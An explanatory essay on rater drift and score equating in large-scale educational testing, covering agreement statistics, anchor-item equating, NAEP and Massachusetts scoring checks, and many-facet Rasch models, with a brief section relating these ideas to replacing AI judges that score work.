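# Rater drift and score equating in large-scale testing, and what they offer AI evaluation

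## What has to stay fixed for scores to be comparable

Large-scale testing programmes report scores for thousands or millions of people, such as college applicants, candidates for a licence, or all the pupils in a state. Colleges use these scores to compare applicants who sat the test at different times, and governments use them to see whether schools are improving. But much of the test changes. Programmes write new questions so that nobody can learn the answers in advance, hire new people to score the essays, and occasionally change how candidates sit the test. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement, have spent about a century developing methods to keep scores comparable despite these changes.

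Suppose that a state's average essay score, on a scale from 1 to 6, rises from 3.4 one year to 3.7 the next. The pupils may have written better. They may also have had an easier question, or the people who scored the essays may have become more generous, or the state may have moved the test from paper to computer. To a first approximation the rise is a sum:

*observed change = change in writers' ability + change in ease of the question + change in raters' leniency + effect of changed testing conditions*

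Adding the four parts gives only an approximation, because the causes can interact. For example, raters might be generous about one topic and strict about another. The state knows the total change, 0.3, but none of the four parts. If the question was 0.2 easier, the raters were 0.2 more lenient, and conditions stayed the same, then the writing got worse by 0.1 even though the average went up.

Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives a simpler example of the problem. The mean score on a 40-question test rises from 27 to 30 between two years, but the questions were different each year. Without further information, we can't tell whether the questions got easier, the candidates got better, or both. With essays, a change in scoring is another possible cause, because a person has to judge each answer.

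One equation cannot determine four unknowns, so testing programmes collect extra data and try to hold all but one term constant in each procedure. When this year's raters rescore a batch of last year's essays, the essays and the question are unchanged, so any systematic difference in the scores comes from the raters. Equating statistically adjusts scores for the difference in difficulty between two sets of questions. A bridge study gives the old and new versions of a test to equivalent groups at the same time, which isolates the effect of the new version, such as a move from paper to screen. Subtracting these three effects leaves the change in ability, which is what users of the scores care about. An error of 0.1 in any of the three therefore produces a false improvement or decline of 0.1.

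### Raters, severity and agreement

The *score scale* is the set of reported numbers or grades whose meaning should stay fixed across years. A *test form* is one set of questions, and a testing programme writes many forms to the same plan. According to ETS, the American testing organisation, it should not matter to candidates which form of a standardised test they take or when they take it. For essays, it also should not matter who scores them, which is harder to achieve.

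An essay is a *constructed response*, an answer that the test-taker writes and that a person, called a *rater*, has to score because no answer key can settle it. Raters work from a *rubric*, a written description of what a response must do to earn each score, and from *anchor papers*, sample responses with agreed scores that show what a 3 or a 4 looks like. Raters still have to use judgement, because a phrase such as "adequate development" doesn't specify how much development is enough, and two conscientious raters can set different thresholds. *Severity* is a rater's general tendency to give lower scores than others would to the same work, and *leniency* is the opposite tendency.

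*Rater drift* is change over time in the scores that raters would give the same work. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe it as change in how raters interpret and use the established scoring criteria. The effect on the score scale is the same whether the old raters changed their habits or the programme hired stricter ones, because either way the same essay now earns a different score.

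Rater drift need not be large. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises one analysis of a testing programme over several administrations. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable. Raters of short English answers became slightly more severe, while raters of English essays became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on pupils was less than one scaled score point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. This is reassuring for that programme, but the account comes from a scoring company. Drifts in opposite directions also partly cancel in a total score, which would not happen in a programme that reports a single essay score.

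Programmes usually monitor their raters by having two of them score the same response and computing how well they agree. There is more than one way to compute this, and the choice matters for comparability. The *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) distinguishes inter-rater agreement, which is consistency in how judges rate the work, from inter-rater reliability, which is consistency in how they rank it.

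| Essay | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Raters A and B rank the essays identically, but B scores every essay one point lower. If A scored all the essays last year and B scores them all this year, the average falls by one point with no change in the writing.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and between A and B it is a perfect 1. A constant difference in severity does not affect it, so it is nearly useless as a check on drift.

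*Exact agreement* is the share of essays to which both raters give the same score. It is zero between A and B, so it does reveal the problem here. But it treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance, and ignores which rater scored lower. If two raters match on 80% of essays, their average scores will hardly differ if the remaining differences are random, but will differ by 0.2 points if one rater is a point lower on all the remaining essays.

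*Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 minus the ratio of two averages. The first is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores on the same essay. The second is the average squared gap across every possible pairing of one rater's scores with the other's, which is the disagreement expected by chance. For A and B the averages are 1 and 5, so kappa is 0.8. For A and C they are 0.8 and 4, so kappa is also 0.8, even though C has the same mean as A and only disagrees about the order of some neighbouring essays. Kappa does fall when severity differs, but it combines severity and scatter in one number and doesn't show which rater is stricter. The difference between the two raters' means is a simpler statistic, and it does distinguish B from C.

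These figures also cannot detect drift shared by all raters when both raters come from the same year's pool. If the whole pool has become half a point more lenient, its members still agree with one another as well as before. To detect the shift, a programme needs current raters to score work that already has a score from an earlier year.

### Equating test forms

Work on the second term in the sum, the ease of the questions, has a longer history. During the First World War, the makers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits, randomly assigned questions to alternate forms, checked each form's difficulty, and treated raw scores on the forms that passed as interchangeable. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces equating to this work. However, even carefully constructed forms that follow the same plan differ somewhat in difficulty.

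If a programme ignored differences in difficulty between test forms and reported raw scores, candidates who drew an easier form would have an advantage. The programme could instead rescale each sitting so that the average is always, say, 50. Kolen points out that candidates who sit the test alongside a weaker group would then gain an advantage, and that the average could never rise or fall, so the programme could not measure the trend it wanted to track.

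Equating estimates the difference in difficulty and removes it. The easiest design to follow uses equivalent groups. Imagine a 60-question test with an established Form 1 and a new Form 2. Staff hand out the two forms alternately, so that neighbours in the room get different ones, and with enough candidates the two groups are about equal in ability. The first group averages 36 on Form 1 and the second averages 37 on Form 2. Ability and conditions are the same for both, so Form 2 must be one point easier. *Mean equating* applies that difference at every score:

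*Form 1 equivalent = Form 2 score − 37 + 36 = Form 2 score − 1*

A candidate who scores 45 on Form 2 therefore receives the same reported score as one who scores 44 on Form 1. Mean equating assumes that the gap in difficulty is the same for weak and strong candidates. If the gap varies, *linear equating* matches the spread of the two sets of scores as well as their means. *Equipercentile equating* instead pairs scores that have the same percentile rank, so the score at the 70th percentile on one form corresponds to the score at the 70th percentile on the other.

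Many programmes cannot give two forms on the same day, often for reasons of security. They give Form 1 one year and Form 2 the next, to groups that may well differ in ability. The remedy is to repeat some questions on both forms. These *anchor items* are the same for everybody, so the difference in how the two groups do on them reflects ability. Continue the example with 20 anchor items:

1. The first year's group averages 36 on Form 1 and answers 60% of the anchor items correctly.
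2. The second year's group averages 40 on Form 2 and answers 65% of the anchor items correctly.
3. The second group is thus 5 percentage points better on identical questions, which on a 60-question form comes to 3 points.
4. Of the observed rise of 4 points, 3 reflect ability, and the remaining point reflects an easier form.
5. The programme subtracts 1 from every Form 2 score. The second group's average becomes 39 in Form 1 terms, a genuine gain of 3.

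Kolen uses the same reasoning and calls it a considerable oversimplification. In his example, the conclusion depends on how a difference in anchor scores is translated into a difference on the whole test. One group averages 72 on a 100-question Form 1, another averages 77 on Form 2, and their anchor scores are 65% and 75%. Simple arithmetic makes the second group 10 points better, so Form 2 must be 5 points harder. Operational methods instead estimate how each group would have done on the form it never took. The Tucker method, for example, assumes that the regression of form scores on anchor scores is the same in both groups. Kolen supposes that this method puts the groups only 4 points apart, which would make Form 2 one point easier on the same data. He adds that no procedure can adjust perfectly when the groups differ.

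For the same reason, the anchor items should form a miniature of the whole test. In another of Kolen's examples, one group is better at one type of question and a second group is better at the other. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75%. On an anchor that draws three quarters of its items from one type, they average 72.5% and 77.5%, which looks like a gap in ability although there is none. Moses gives the long-standing rule of thumb as at least 20 anchor items, or 20% of the test, and recommends putting them in similar positions on both forms, since an item's position can affect how candidates do on it.

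Moses lists six requirements for a successful equating. The two forms should measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Candidates at any level of ability should have no reason to prefer one form over the other. The conversion should come out the same whichever group of people supplies the data, and converting from Form 1 to Form 2 should be the exact inverse of converting from Form 2 to Form 1. This last requirement rules out ordinary regression, because the best prediction of Form 1 scores from Form 2 scores is not the inverse of the best prediction of Form 2 scores from Form 1 scores. Psychometricians treat these requirements as ideals that no real test meets perfectly.

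For essays, the difficult requirement is that testing conditions stay the same. These conditions include scoring procedures as well as instructions, layout, timing, permitted aids and the choice of paper or computer. The programme controls all of these, but Moses notes that what is at stake for candidates and how they prepared can matter too. A multiple-choice anchor item has the same key every year, but an essay question can keep its wording and still be scored more leniently the second time it appears. The second group will then look more able than it is, and equating will build the raters' leniency into the scale. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) make the general point in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* that once scoring standards change, the difference between groups on repeated essay questions no longer reflects ability alone. Anchor items therefore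 separate ability from difficulty only when rater leniency has not changed or the programme has measured the change separately.

An error in the score conversion can affect everyone who took the test, as Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, whereas a rater who misjudges an essay harms one candidate. Errors also tend to accumulate when a programme equates many forms. Kolen says that in some circumstances a programme does better not to equate at all.

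Many programmes now equate with *item response theory*, a family of models that place people and questions on one scale. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the odds that a person answers a question correctly equal *e* raised to the power (ability − difficulty). The unit of both ability and difficulty is the *logit*. One logit more of ability, or one less of difficulty, multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and a person one logit abler has a chance of about 73%. Other models let questions differ in how sharply they distinguish strong from weak candidates, or allow for guessing. If the model fits, the anchor items put the difficulties of all the other questions on the old scale, and a candidate's ability estimate means the same whichever questions they answered. The usual versions assume that the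 test measures a single ability. The many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model with a term for the severity of each rater.

### The same question for AI judges

Developers increasingly use an *AI judge*, a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, where they might once have paid human raters. They often replace the judge with a newer model while keeping the same rubric. If average scores then rise, the work may have improved or the new judge may be more lenient, and the sum at the start of this section applies unchanged. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, observe that replacing one automated scoring engine with another raises the same issues as comparing two occasions of human scoring, even if the second engine is an improved version of the first. If the developer trains the new judge partly on the old judge's verdicts,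 the new judge can inherit the old one's errors, and close agreement between the two is then weak evidence that either is right. Human raters also learn from earlier scores, but they use a limited set of anchor papers with agreed scores, while a training set may hold a great many verdicts that no person ever checked. It is an open question whether the practices that keep a human score scale steady would still work over a long run of such replacements, and the answer depends on which of the four terms each practice holds fixed.

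## Checking raters during live scoring: NAEP and a state essay programme

Programmes mostly address rater leniency during scoring, when a supervisor can retrain a rater and send the affected essays to someone else. Two American programmes publish detailed rules for this. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), tests samples of pupils to follow trends in achievement. Massachusetts tests its pupils with the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System, and its scoring specifications, MCAS (2017), cover both essays and shorter answers.

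Supervisors can check only a sample of the work. According to NCES, 128 raters scored 2,062,555 answers to NAEP mathematics questions in 2022, or about 16,000 each, on a schedule of a little over five weeks.

Massachusetts has since added scoring software. Raters still score thousands of essays to train it, handle the essays it cannot score, and check a percentage of responses (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2024). California also splits scoring between raters and software, and the California Department of Education's *Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026) lists the routing rules. The checks below apply to the human raters.

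### Training and qualification

In 2017, raters of tenth-grade compositions in Massachusetts gave each composition a score from 1 to 6 for topic development and another from 1 to 4 for English conventions. New raters began training with the rubric and the anchor papers. The state's education department approved every anchor paper, and the scoring contractor could not change one without the department's consent. The new raters then scored practice responses alone, and after each one the trainer gave the agreed score and the reasons for it. Some practice responses were deliberately hard to score, such as very short essays or essays strong in one respect and weak in another.

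NAEP trainers work in much the same way. NCES's *Practice Sets* describes sets of 10 to 12 responses, usually with the straightforward ones first. After each set, the trainer counts how many raters gave a response a 1, a 2 and so on, so the team can see where raters disagree.

To qualify in Massachusetts, the rater scores ten more responses. On both scales, at least 70% of the scores must match the agreed score exactly and at least 90% must be within one point. A trainer goes over the responses with anyone who fails, then gives them a second set. A rater who fails the second set may not score that question. NAEP's threshold depends on the number of score levels. *Qualifying Sets* (NCES, 2008) lists 90% exact agreement for questions with two levels, 80% for three, and 70% for four to six. NAEP trainers also have more discretion. They can let a rater who fails start on probation, provide more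 training, or ask for the rater's removal.

With only ten responses in a set, chance affects who passes. A rater who would match the agreed score on 60% of essays in the long run has a 38% chance of matching at least seven out of ten, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. These figures ignore the rule about near misses and any benefit from retraining. A rater whose long-run rate is 80% still fails a given set about one time in eight.

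Massachusetts therefore keeps testing its raters. From the second day, each rater starts the morning by scoring five responses, called a recalibration set, and may go straight on to live essays after matching at least four of the agreed scores. Otherwise a supervisor discusses the set with the rater, using the original anchor papers, and decides when the rater can start. Five responses are too few to judge a rater by, because one who matches the agreed score 80% of the time will fall short about one morning in four, and one who matches it 60% of the time will pass about one morning in three. Supervisors treat a poor result as a reason to retrain the rater and watch them more closely. Under the older rules in NCES's *Calibration of Scoring Raters*, NAEP teams recalibrated even more often, at the start of a shift and after any break longer than fifteen minutes.

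### Validity responses, second scoring and backreading

On the first full day of live scoring, each rater's essays include ten *validity responses*, placed at random, whose scores scoring staff have already agreed. They are unmarked, so they show how the rater scores when unaware of being tested. A supervisor stops any rater who does badly on them.

A different contractor, Pearson, scored grades 3 to 8 and used validity responses as its main check for the whole season. They made up 6% of English responses for the first two days and 4% after that. On essays with two scores, raters had to match the agreed score 65% of the time and come within one point 96% of the time. If a rater was below standard after ten validity responses, the system sent a warning. If the rater did not improve over five more, it locked them out until they passed a new ten-response test. A rater who fell below standard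 again at a later check had to leave the project, and Pearson reset their scores.

In *second scoring*, two raters score the same response without seeing each other's scores. Massachusetts did this for every high-school response and for 10% of responses in the lower grades. NAEP's rule is 5% of responses in large samples and 25% in small ones, according to NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement*. For a typical question, that means about 1,000 responses out of 20,000, or 500 out of 2,000. If raters agree on 80% of responses, the standard error of that figure is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 responses and 1.8 with 500, so the higher rate gives the small sample nearly the same precision.

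When two Massachusetts raters differ by more than one point, a supervisor also scores the response. Raters whose scores need this more than 10% of the time face counselling, retraining or dismissal. When the two scores differ by exactly one point, the state adds them for tenth-grade compositions and takes the higher one for all other responses. Because it takes the higher score, changing the share of responses scored twice would slightly shift the state's scale, even if the raters scored as before. Suppose a quarter of pairs differ by one point. Taking the higher score adds half a point, on average, to each of those responses. The average score then rises by 0.125 if every response is scored twice, but by only 0.0125 if a tenth of them are.

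In *backreading*, a supervisor reviews responses that a rater has already scored. Massachusetts supervisors review at least ten per rater in a full day, and more for raters who are struggling. If the two scores differ, the supervisor's replaces the rater's. At the end of the day, supervisors combine these results with those from the morning's recalibration set. If the rater is below 70% exact agreement or 90% agreement within one point, they void all of the rater's scores from that shift and return the essays to the queue for other raters. A rater can be retrained twice on any one question and is dismissed from that question after falling below the standard a third time.

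In 2008, NCES's *Backreading* set a daily target for NAEP of checking at least 5% of all raters' work. The later NCES overview, with scoring data up to 2023, still gives about 5% of each rater's output, so the figure seems to have lasted. Supervisors start early in the session with the raters who struggled in training. When several raters make the same mistake, supervisors stop the scoring and retrain the group. NAEP's schedules also leave open days, where possible, in case responses need rescoring.

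Massachusetts team leaders, who each oversee at most eleven raters, can see some of the results at the scoring tables, but other reports go only to content specialists, managers and the scoring director. According to NCES's *Scoring Monitoring*, NAEP sends reports every night to its development, scoring and analysis staff, and makes each team's trainer responsible for preventing drift. Supervisors can also call up a table that compares one rater's scores with those colleagues gave the same responses. Exact matches lie on the diagonal, so if most of the other entries fall on one side of it, the rater is stricter or more generous than the rest of the team.

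### How much drift validity responses can detect

A rater's deviation on a validity response is the score they gave minus the agreed score. The average deviation estimates how lenient or severe the rater is. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.6, then over twenty responses

*standard error = 0.6 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.13*

An average anywhere within about 0.26 of zero is thus compatible with a rater who scores exactly to the standard. Suppose that a supervisor acts only when the average falls outside the equivalent range for the number of responses, which would happen by chance to 5% of perfectly good raters. The chance of catching a lenient rater is then:

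| Validity responses | Standard error | Rater 0.3 points too lenient | Rater 0.1 points too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 35% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 61% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.06 | over 99% | 38% |
| 300 | 0.03 | over 99% | 82% |

From the third day, Pearson expected each rater to score between 6 and 19 validity responses a day. At that rate, a rater would take one to four days to score 20 of them and three to ten working weeks to score 300. A programme can therefore catch a badly lenient rater within a week, but it is very unlikely to catch one who is off by 0.1 before the season ends.

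Pooling raters' scores helps detect drift they all share. With 100 raters and twenty responses each, the standard error of the overall average is about 0.013, provided the deviations are independent. They aren't independent if everyone scores the same twenty responses, because one odd essay or doubtful agreed score then moves every rater's average. If these shared effects made up a fifth of the variance, the standard error would be about 0.06, and adding raters would barely reduce it. The programme would need more validity responses to bring it down.

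A bigger problem is that the Massachusetts standard is an agreement rate, which ignores the direction of errors. A rater can meet it while scoring 30% of essays one point too high. If every rater did this, they would all pass their checks, but the state's average would rise by 0.3 points, as much as the whole rise in the earlier example.

### What predicts a rater's accuracy

Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied raters in an English programme that 11 American states and territories used in 2017. The data are 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters, in 98 teams, gave to 15,087 validity responses. Palermo left out the full essays, so the results concern shorter answers scored from 0 to 2. Palermo works for Measurement Incorporated, a scoring company with an interest in how accurate raters appear.

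Palermo measured accuracy by the size of the gap between a rater's score and the agreed score. The gap averaged 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error in roughly one of every seven responses. Palermo then fitted a model that divides the variation in these gaps among its sources. Teams accounted for about 1% of it, questions for 3%, raters for 3% and individual responses for 22%, with the remaining 71% unexplained. The size of the error therefore varied much more with the response being scored than with the rater.

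Performance in the qualifying test weakly predicted later accuracy. For each extra percentage point of exact agreement, the average gap was less than 0.001 smaller. Raters who had given any score two points away from the agreed one while qualifying had gaps 0.02 larger than their peers', or about one extra one-point error in every fifty responses. Gaps were 0.012 larger on the evening shift. Scoring experience, level of education and current work as a teacher made no difference, and remote raters were about as accurate as those in scoring centres. These results give little support for requiring experienced raters or former teachers, as some states do.

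The type of task mattered more. Gaps were 0.044 larger on writing tasks than on research tasks, possibly because each research question had its own rubric while writing tasks shared general ones. NAEP also uses a general six-point guide for writing and a specific guide for every other question, according to NCES. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) gives an example of making a rubric more explicit, in which developers stopped asking for a "thorough and accurate explanation" and instead asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30%.

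Palermo suggests that raters accounted for so little of the variation because training and monitoring had worked. That may well be right, but the study had no unmonitored raters for comparison. It also had no data on people who failed to qualify, so it cannot show how much worse their scoring would have been.

Average accuracy did not change over the season, although individual raters varied from day to day. This is weaker evidence against drift than it sounds, because the size of a gap doesn't show whether the score was too high or too low. If one-point errors were evenly split between too high and too low at first, then all became too high, the average gap would stay at 0.15 while the average score rose by 0.15.

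### How drift can escape the checks

Validity responses only work while raters mistake them for live essays. Palermo's data include about 35 for each question, and these made up 5% of the responses scored. A rater who stayed on one question would therefore have scored all 35 after about 700 responses, and any more would be repeats. A rater who recognises an essay may remember its score or take more care over it, and will then look more accurate than they are on live work.

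Validity responses may also be too easy. Pearson's supervisors picked them out of live work when they came across a "solid" example, and a response could enter a Massachusetts recalibration set if two people had already given it the same score. Both rules favour clear-cut cases. A rater who becomes slightly more lenient will still give a 3 to an obvious 3, but will start giving a 4 to essays on the border between the two, so a set of obvious cases can miss this drift entirely. Measurement Incorporated, by contrast, says that its validity responses represent the range that raters encounter. Given how much accuracy varied between responses in Palermo's study, I would want to see that range documented before trusting a high agreement rate.

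Backreading covers ordinary live work, so it avoids both problems. However, NAEP supervisors see the rater's score during review and may defer to it. If an essay could reasonably get a 3 or a 4, a supervisor who sees a 4 has little reason to object, so a rater who always chooses the higher score can keep passing review. Hiding the first score would prevent this. Pearson did this when two raters differed by more than one point, sending the response for a blind third reading. Supervisors also concentrate on raters who are already struggling, so backreading results give a poor estimate of the pool's average leniency.

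Second scoring covers the whole pool, but it cannot detect a shift that all the raters share. Agreement statistics also depend on how raters work. In 2002 NAEP often had two or more raters discuss a difficult piece of writing, but by 2007 every rater scored alone. NCES attributes the significant difference in agreement statistics between those years mainly to changes in procedure like this one.

Validity responses should reveal a shift shared by all the raters because, according to Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency*, experts set the scores for these responses independently of the raters. This protection weakens when a programme keeps adding recently scored responses to its checks. Massachusetts, for example, drew its recalibration responses from recently scored essays. If the raters had become more lenient by the third week, two of them could agree on a score that was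 too high, a supervisor who had drifted with them could approve it, and the next morning's recalibration would train everyone to the more lenient standard. The main safeguard is the original set of anchor papers, since their scores stay fixed and raters return to them each day. When NAEP reuses a question, it can go further, according to NCES, by qualifying raters on responses from previous years, whose scores this year's raters had no part in setting.

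## The Golden State Examination: estimating each rater's severity over time

Validity responses take up raters' time, so a programme can use only a few per rater per day. Raters score far more live essays, and those scores can also be used to estimate severity, as long as some of the essays go to more than one rater. The many-facet Rasch model, available since 1989, is a standard tool for doing this. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, used a closely related model to follow the raters of an essay in the Golden State Examination, a set of end-of-course tests for high-school pupils in California. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive scoring periods and passed the results back while scoring was still going on.

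### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet version of the Rasch model adds rater severity to ability and difficulty, and handles scores with more than two levels by looking at one step of the scale at a time. For any score *k* above the lowest:

*log-odds of k rather than k − 1 = writer's ability − task difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and all the terms are in logits. Greater ability makes the higher score more likely. A harder task makes it less likely for every writer, and a more severe rater makes it less likely for every essay they score. Each step between scores has its own threshold, which is the same for all writers and raters. Moving from a 5 to a 6, for example, may be much harder than moving from a 2 to a 3.

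Suppose a writer has an ability of 1.0, the task has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold for a 4 is 0.8. With a rater of severity zero, the four terms add to zero, so an essay that gets either a 3 or a 4 has a 50% chance of the 4. With a rater half a logit more severe, the sum is −0.5, the odds are *e* to the power −0.5, or 0.61 to 1, and the chance of the 4 falls to about 38%. A full logit of extra severity would reduce it to 27%.

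The effect of half a logit of severity on scores depends on the distance between the scale's thresholds. On a six-point scale with thresholds one logit apart, it lowers the average score of a writer in the middle of the scale, which would otherwise be 3.5, by about 0.49 points. With thresholds two logits apart, the drop is only 0.25 points. A drift reported in logits therefore means little to users of the scores until somebody converts it to score points.

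Software fits the model by finding the abilities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the observed scores most probable. Two writers who both received a 4 can then get different ability estimates if one had a stricter rater. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews an early application by Lunz, Wright and Linacre (1990) to a certification examination in which 18 raters scored 15 tissue slides from each of 217 candidates. Each rater was about equally strict from slide to slide, but the raters differed significantly in severity, so a candidate's raw total depended partly on who had scored the slides.

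The standard version of the model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe towards every writer, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. It also ignores the order in which a rater sees the essays. Hughes and Keeling found in 1984 that an essay scored higher when it followed a poor one, and giving raters model essays did not remove the effect. Mignemi and colleagues add a term for the previous essay and let a rater's ability to tell good work from bad change over the scoring sequence, as it might with practice or fatigue.

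### Why raters have to share essays

Suppose rater A averages 3.2 and rater B averages 3.6, on different essays. Either A is stricter or A had weaker essays, and no model can separate these explanations using the scores alone. If both raters score the same 50 essays, differences in essay quality can't explain the gap between their averages, so the gap reflects severity.

The model can compare raters A and C even if they share no essays, as long as each shares some with rater B, but the comparison has more error. On the scale with thresholds one logit apart, the estimated difference between two raters who share 50 essays has a standard error of about 0.20 logits. If A and C each share 50 essays with B instead, the standard error of the difference between A and C is about 0.29 logits.

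Park gives an example of a workable but uneven design in which ten raters score 1,080 essays, with two raters for each essay. Raters 1 and 2 share 20 essays, raters 2 and 3 share 40, and so on round the ring to raters 10 and 1, who share 30. The shared essays link every rater to every other, directly or through other raters, but rater 1 scores only 50 essays while rater 9 scores 400. In a balanced design, each of the 45 possible pairs would share 24 essays. In simulations with a related rating model, DeCarlo (2010) recovered the raters' characteristics well even from uneven designs, although the errors were larger for raters who had scored few essays.

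The model can't compare the severity of raters in two groups that score no essays in common, such as a morning team and an evening team. If every evening rater were half a logit more severe and every writer they scored were half a logit more able, the model would predict exactly the same scores. The programme can still compare the teams if it assigns essays to them at random, because the two sets of writers will then be about equally able.

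### Letting severity vary over time

The standard model assumes that each rater's severity stays the same throughout scoring. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes several ways to relax this assumption. The simplest adds a term for each period, such as an hour, a day or a session, to measure how strict the raters were on average in that period. But the term would not change if half the raters became stricter and the other half became more lenient by the same amount.

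A fuller version replaces each rater's single severity with a separate one for every period:

*log-odds of k rather than k − 1 = ability − task difficulty − severity of this rater in this period − threshold for k*

In the form that Uto attributes to Hoskens and Wilson, a rater's severity in a given period can also differ from task to task. Letting severity vary in these ways makes each estimate less precise. With 100 raters and five periods, there are 500 severities to estimate, each from roughly a fifth of one rater's scores.

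Uto's own model recovers some of the lost precision by assuming that severity usually changes gradually. It treats a rater's severity in each period as a random step from the previous period's, and estimates a typical step size for each rater, which is small for stable raters. If a rater scored only a few essays on Wednesday, the estimate for Wednesday stays close to Tuesday's, so odd essays cannot move it far. Uto reports that these estimates are more accurate than those from models that treat the periods as unrelated. The model suits slow drift better than sudden changes, such as those after retraining, which it would partly smooth away.

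### Five scoring periods in California

Wilson and Case had already tried giving raters their own severity estimates. Working in half-day intervals over two scoring occasions, they produced feedback that raters could interpret. Raters still drifted significantly between periods, and some benefited from the feedback more than others.

Hoskens and Wilson extended this work to the Golden State essay. They estimated severities with a modified linear logistic test model, a relative of the Rasch model that treats the difficulty of getting a given score as a sum of components, here including the rater and the period. Table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters, received the estimates, interpreted them and reported back to their raters, who then continued scoring.

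Over the five periods, both strict and lenient raters drifted towards the mean, as a programme would hope. If a rater starts half a logit stricter than the mean and ends at the mean, the borderline writer in the earlier example goes from a 38% chance of the higher score to a 50% chance. Hoskens and Wilson had planned a comparison to test whether the feedback was responsible for the drift, but as Park recounts, the results did not show that it was. The design made a clean test difficult, because a table leader who learns that some raters are too strict may well mention it to the whole table, including raters who are meant to go without feedback.

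Measurement error alone would also produce some movement towards the mean. Suppose that raters' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and that each period's estimate has a standard error of 0.2. A rater whose estimate is 0.6 above the mean in the first period is probably strict, but chance has probably raised the estimate too. The best guess for the true severity is only about 0.42 above the mean, so the next estimate will on average be 0.18 closer to the mean even if the rater has not changed. Lenient raters will seem to become stricter in the same way. The Golden State raters may still have changed, but this effect is a reason to want a comparison group before crediting the feedback.

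Training also left significant differences in severity among raters of the Occupational English Test. Lumley and McNamara (1995) followed the raters over three occasions, the first two of which were training sessions, and concluded that a programme should estimate severity afresh at every administration and adjust the scores for it.

### Drift in other programmes

Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 raters who scored the work of 8,285 elementary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted the many-facet model separately to each day's scores and found significant differences in severity between raters, and in the same rater from day to day. A programme that calibrated these raters on the first day and used the results all week would have adjusted incorrectly for some of them.

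Leckie and Baird (2011) studied the raters of England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds and found no significant drift on average, although individual raters were significantly unstable over time. Both findings can hold because independent drifts mostly cancel in the average. If the severity of each of 100 raters shifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, their average severity typically shifts by only about 0.03 logits. The national average therefore barely changes, but a pupil whose essay goes to a rater who has shifted by 0.3 logits is affected by the full shift.

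Drift can last much longer than a week or a season. Casabianca and colleagues (2015) examined observers' ratings of lessons by 458 middle-school teachers over nearly two years. Drift was very large in the observers' first days and continued throughout. By the end, the observers differed more from one another than at the start, the opposite of what happened in California. Teaching may also improve during the year, so if observers score each lesson on the day it takes place, a rise in scores could come from the teachers or from the observers. Scoring recorded lessons out of order separates the two, because the same observer can score an October lesson and a May lesson in the same week.

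The multi-state programme whose scores moved by less than one scaled score point is the most reassuring of these cases, but Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) measured the combined effect on pupils' total scores over three annual administrations, from 2016 to 2018. Congdon and McQueen tested whether individual raters' severity had changed by more than chance would explain. With a large data set, even quite small changes can pass that test. The 2019 study also had a firmer reference point because, according to Measurement Inc., it compared raters' scores with expert scores on validity responses.

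Raters can change in ways other than severity. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) used many-facet Rasch methods on the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature examination to look for raters whose accuracy or use of the score categories changed. Park's simulations suggest that such changes can matter more than changes in severity. The share of essays that a statistical model put in the right score category hardly changed when raters became stricter or more lenient, but it changed more when raters became better or worse at telling good essays from bad. That makes sense for a model that estimates and adjusts for each rater's severity. The finding doesn't carry over to a programme that reports raw scores, because those scores include the rater's severity.

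### When the whole pool moves

In a many-facet analysis, predicted scores depend on ability minus severity, so adding the same amount to every ability and every severity leaves the predictions unchanged. Software therefore needs a convention to fix the scale, and a common one is to set the raters' average severity at zero.

Now suppose that three raters all become half a logit more lenient between two years, while the average writer stays exactly as able as before. The new year's analysis sets the average severity at zero again:

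| | True value, year 1 | True value, year 2 | Estimate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of rater A | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Severity of rater B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Severity of rater C | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ability of average writer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

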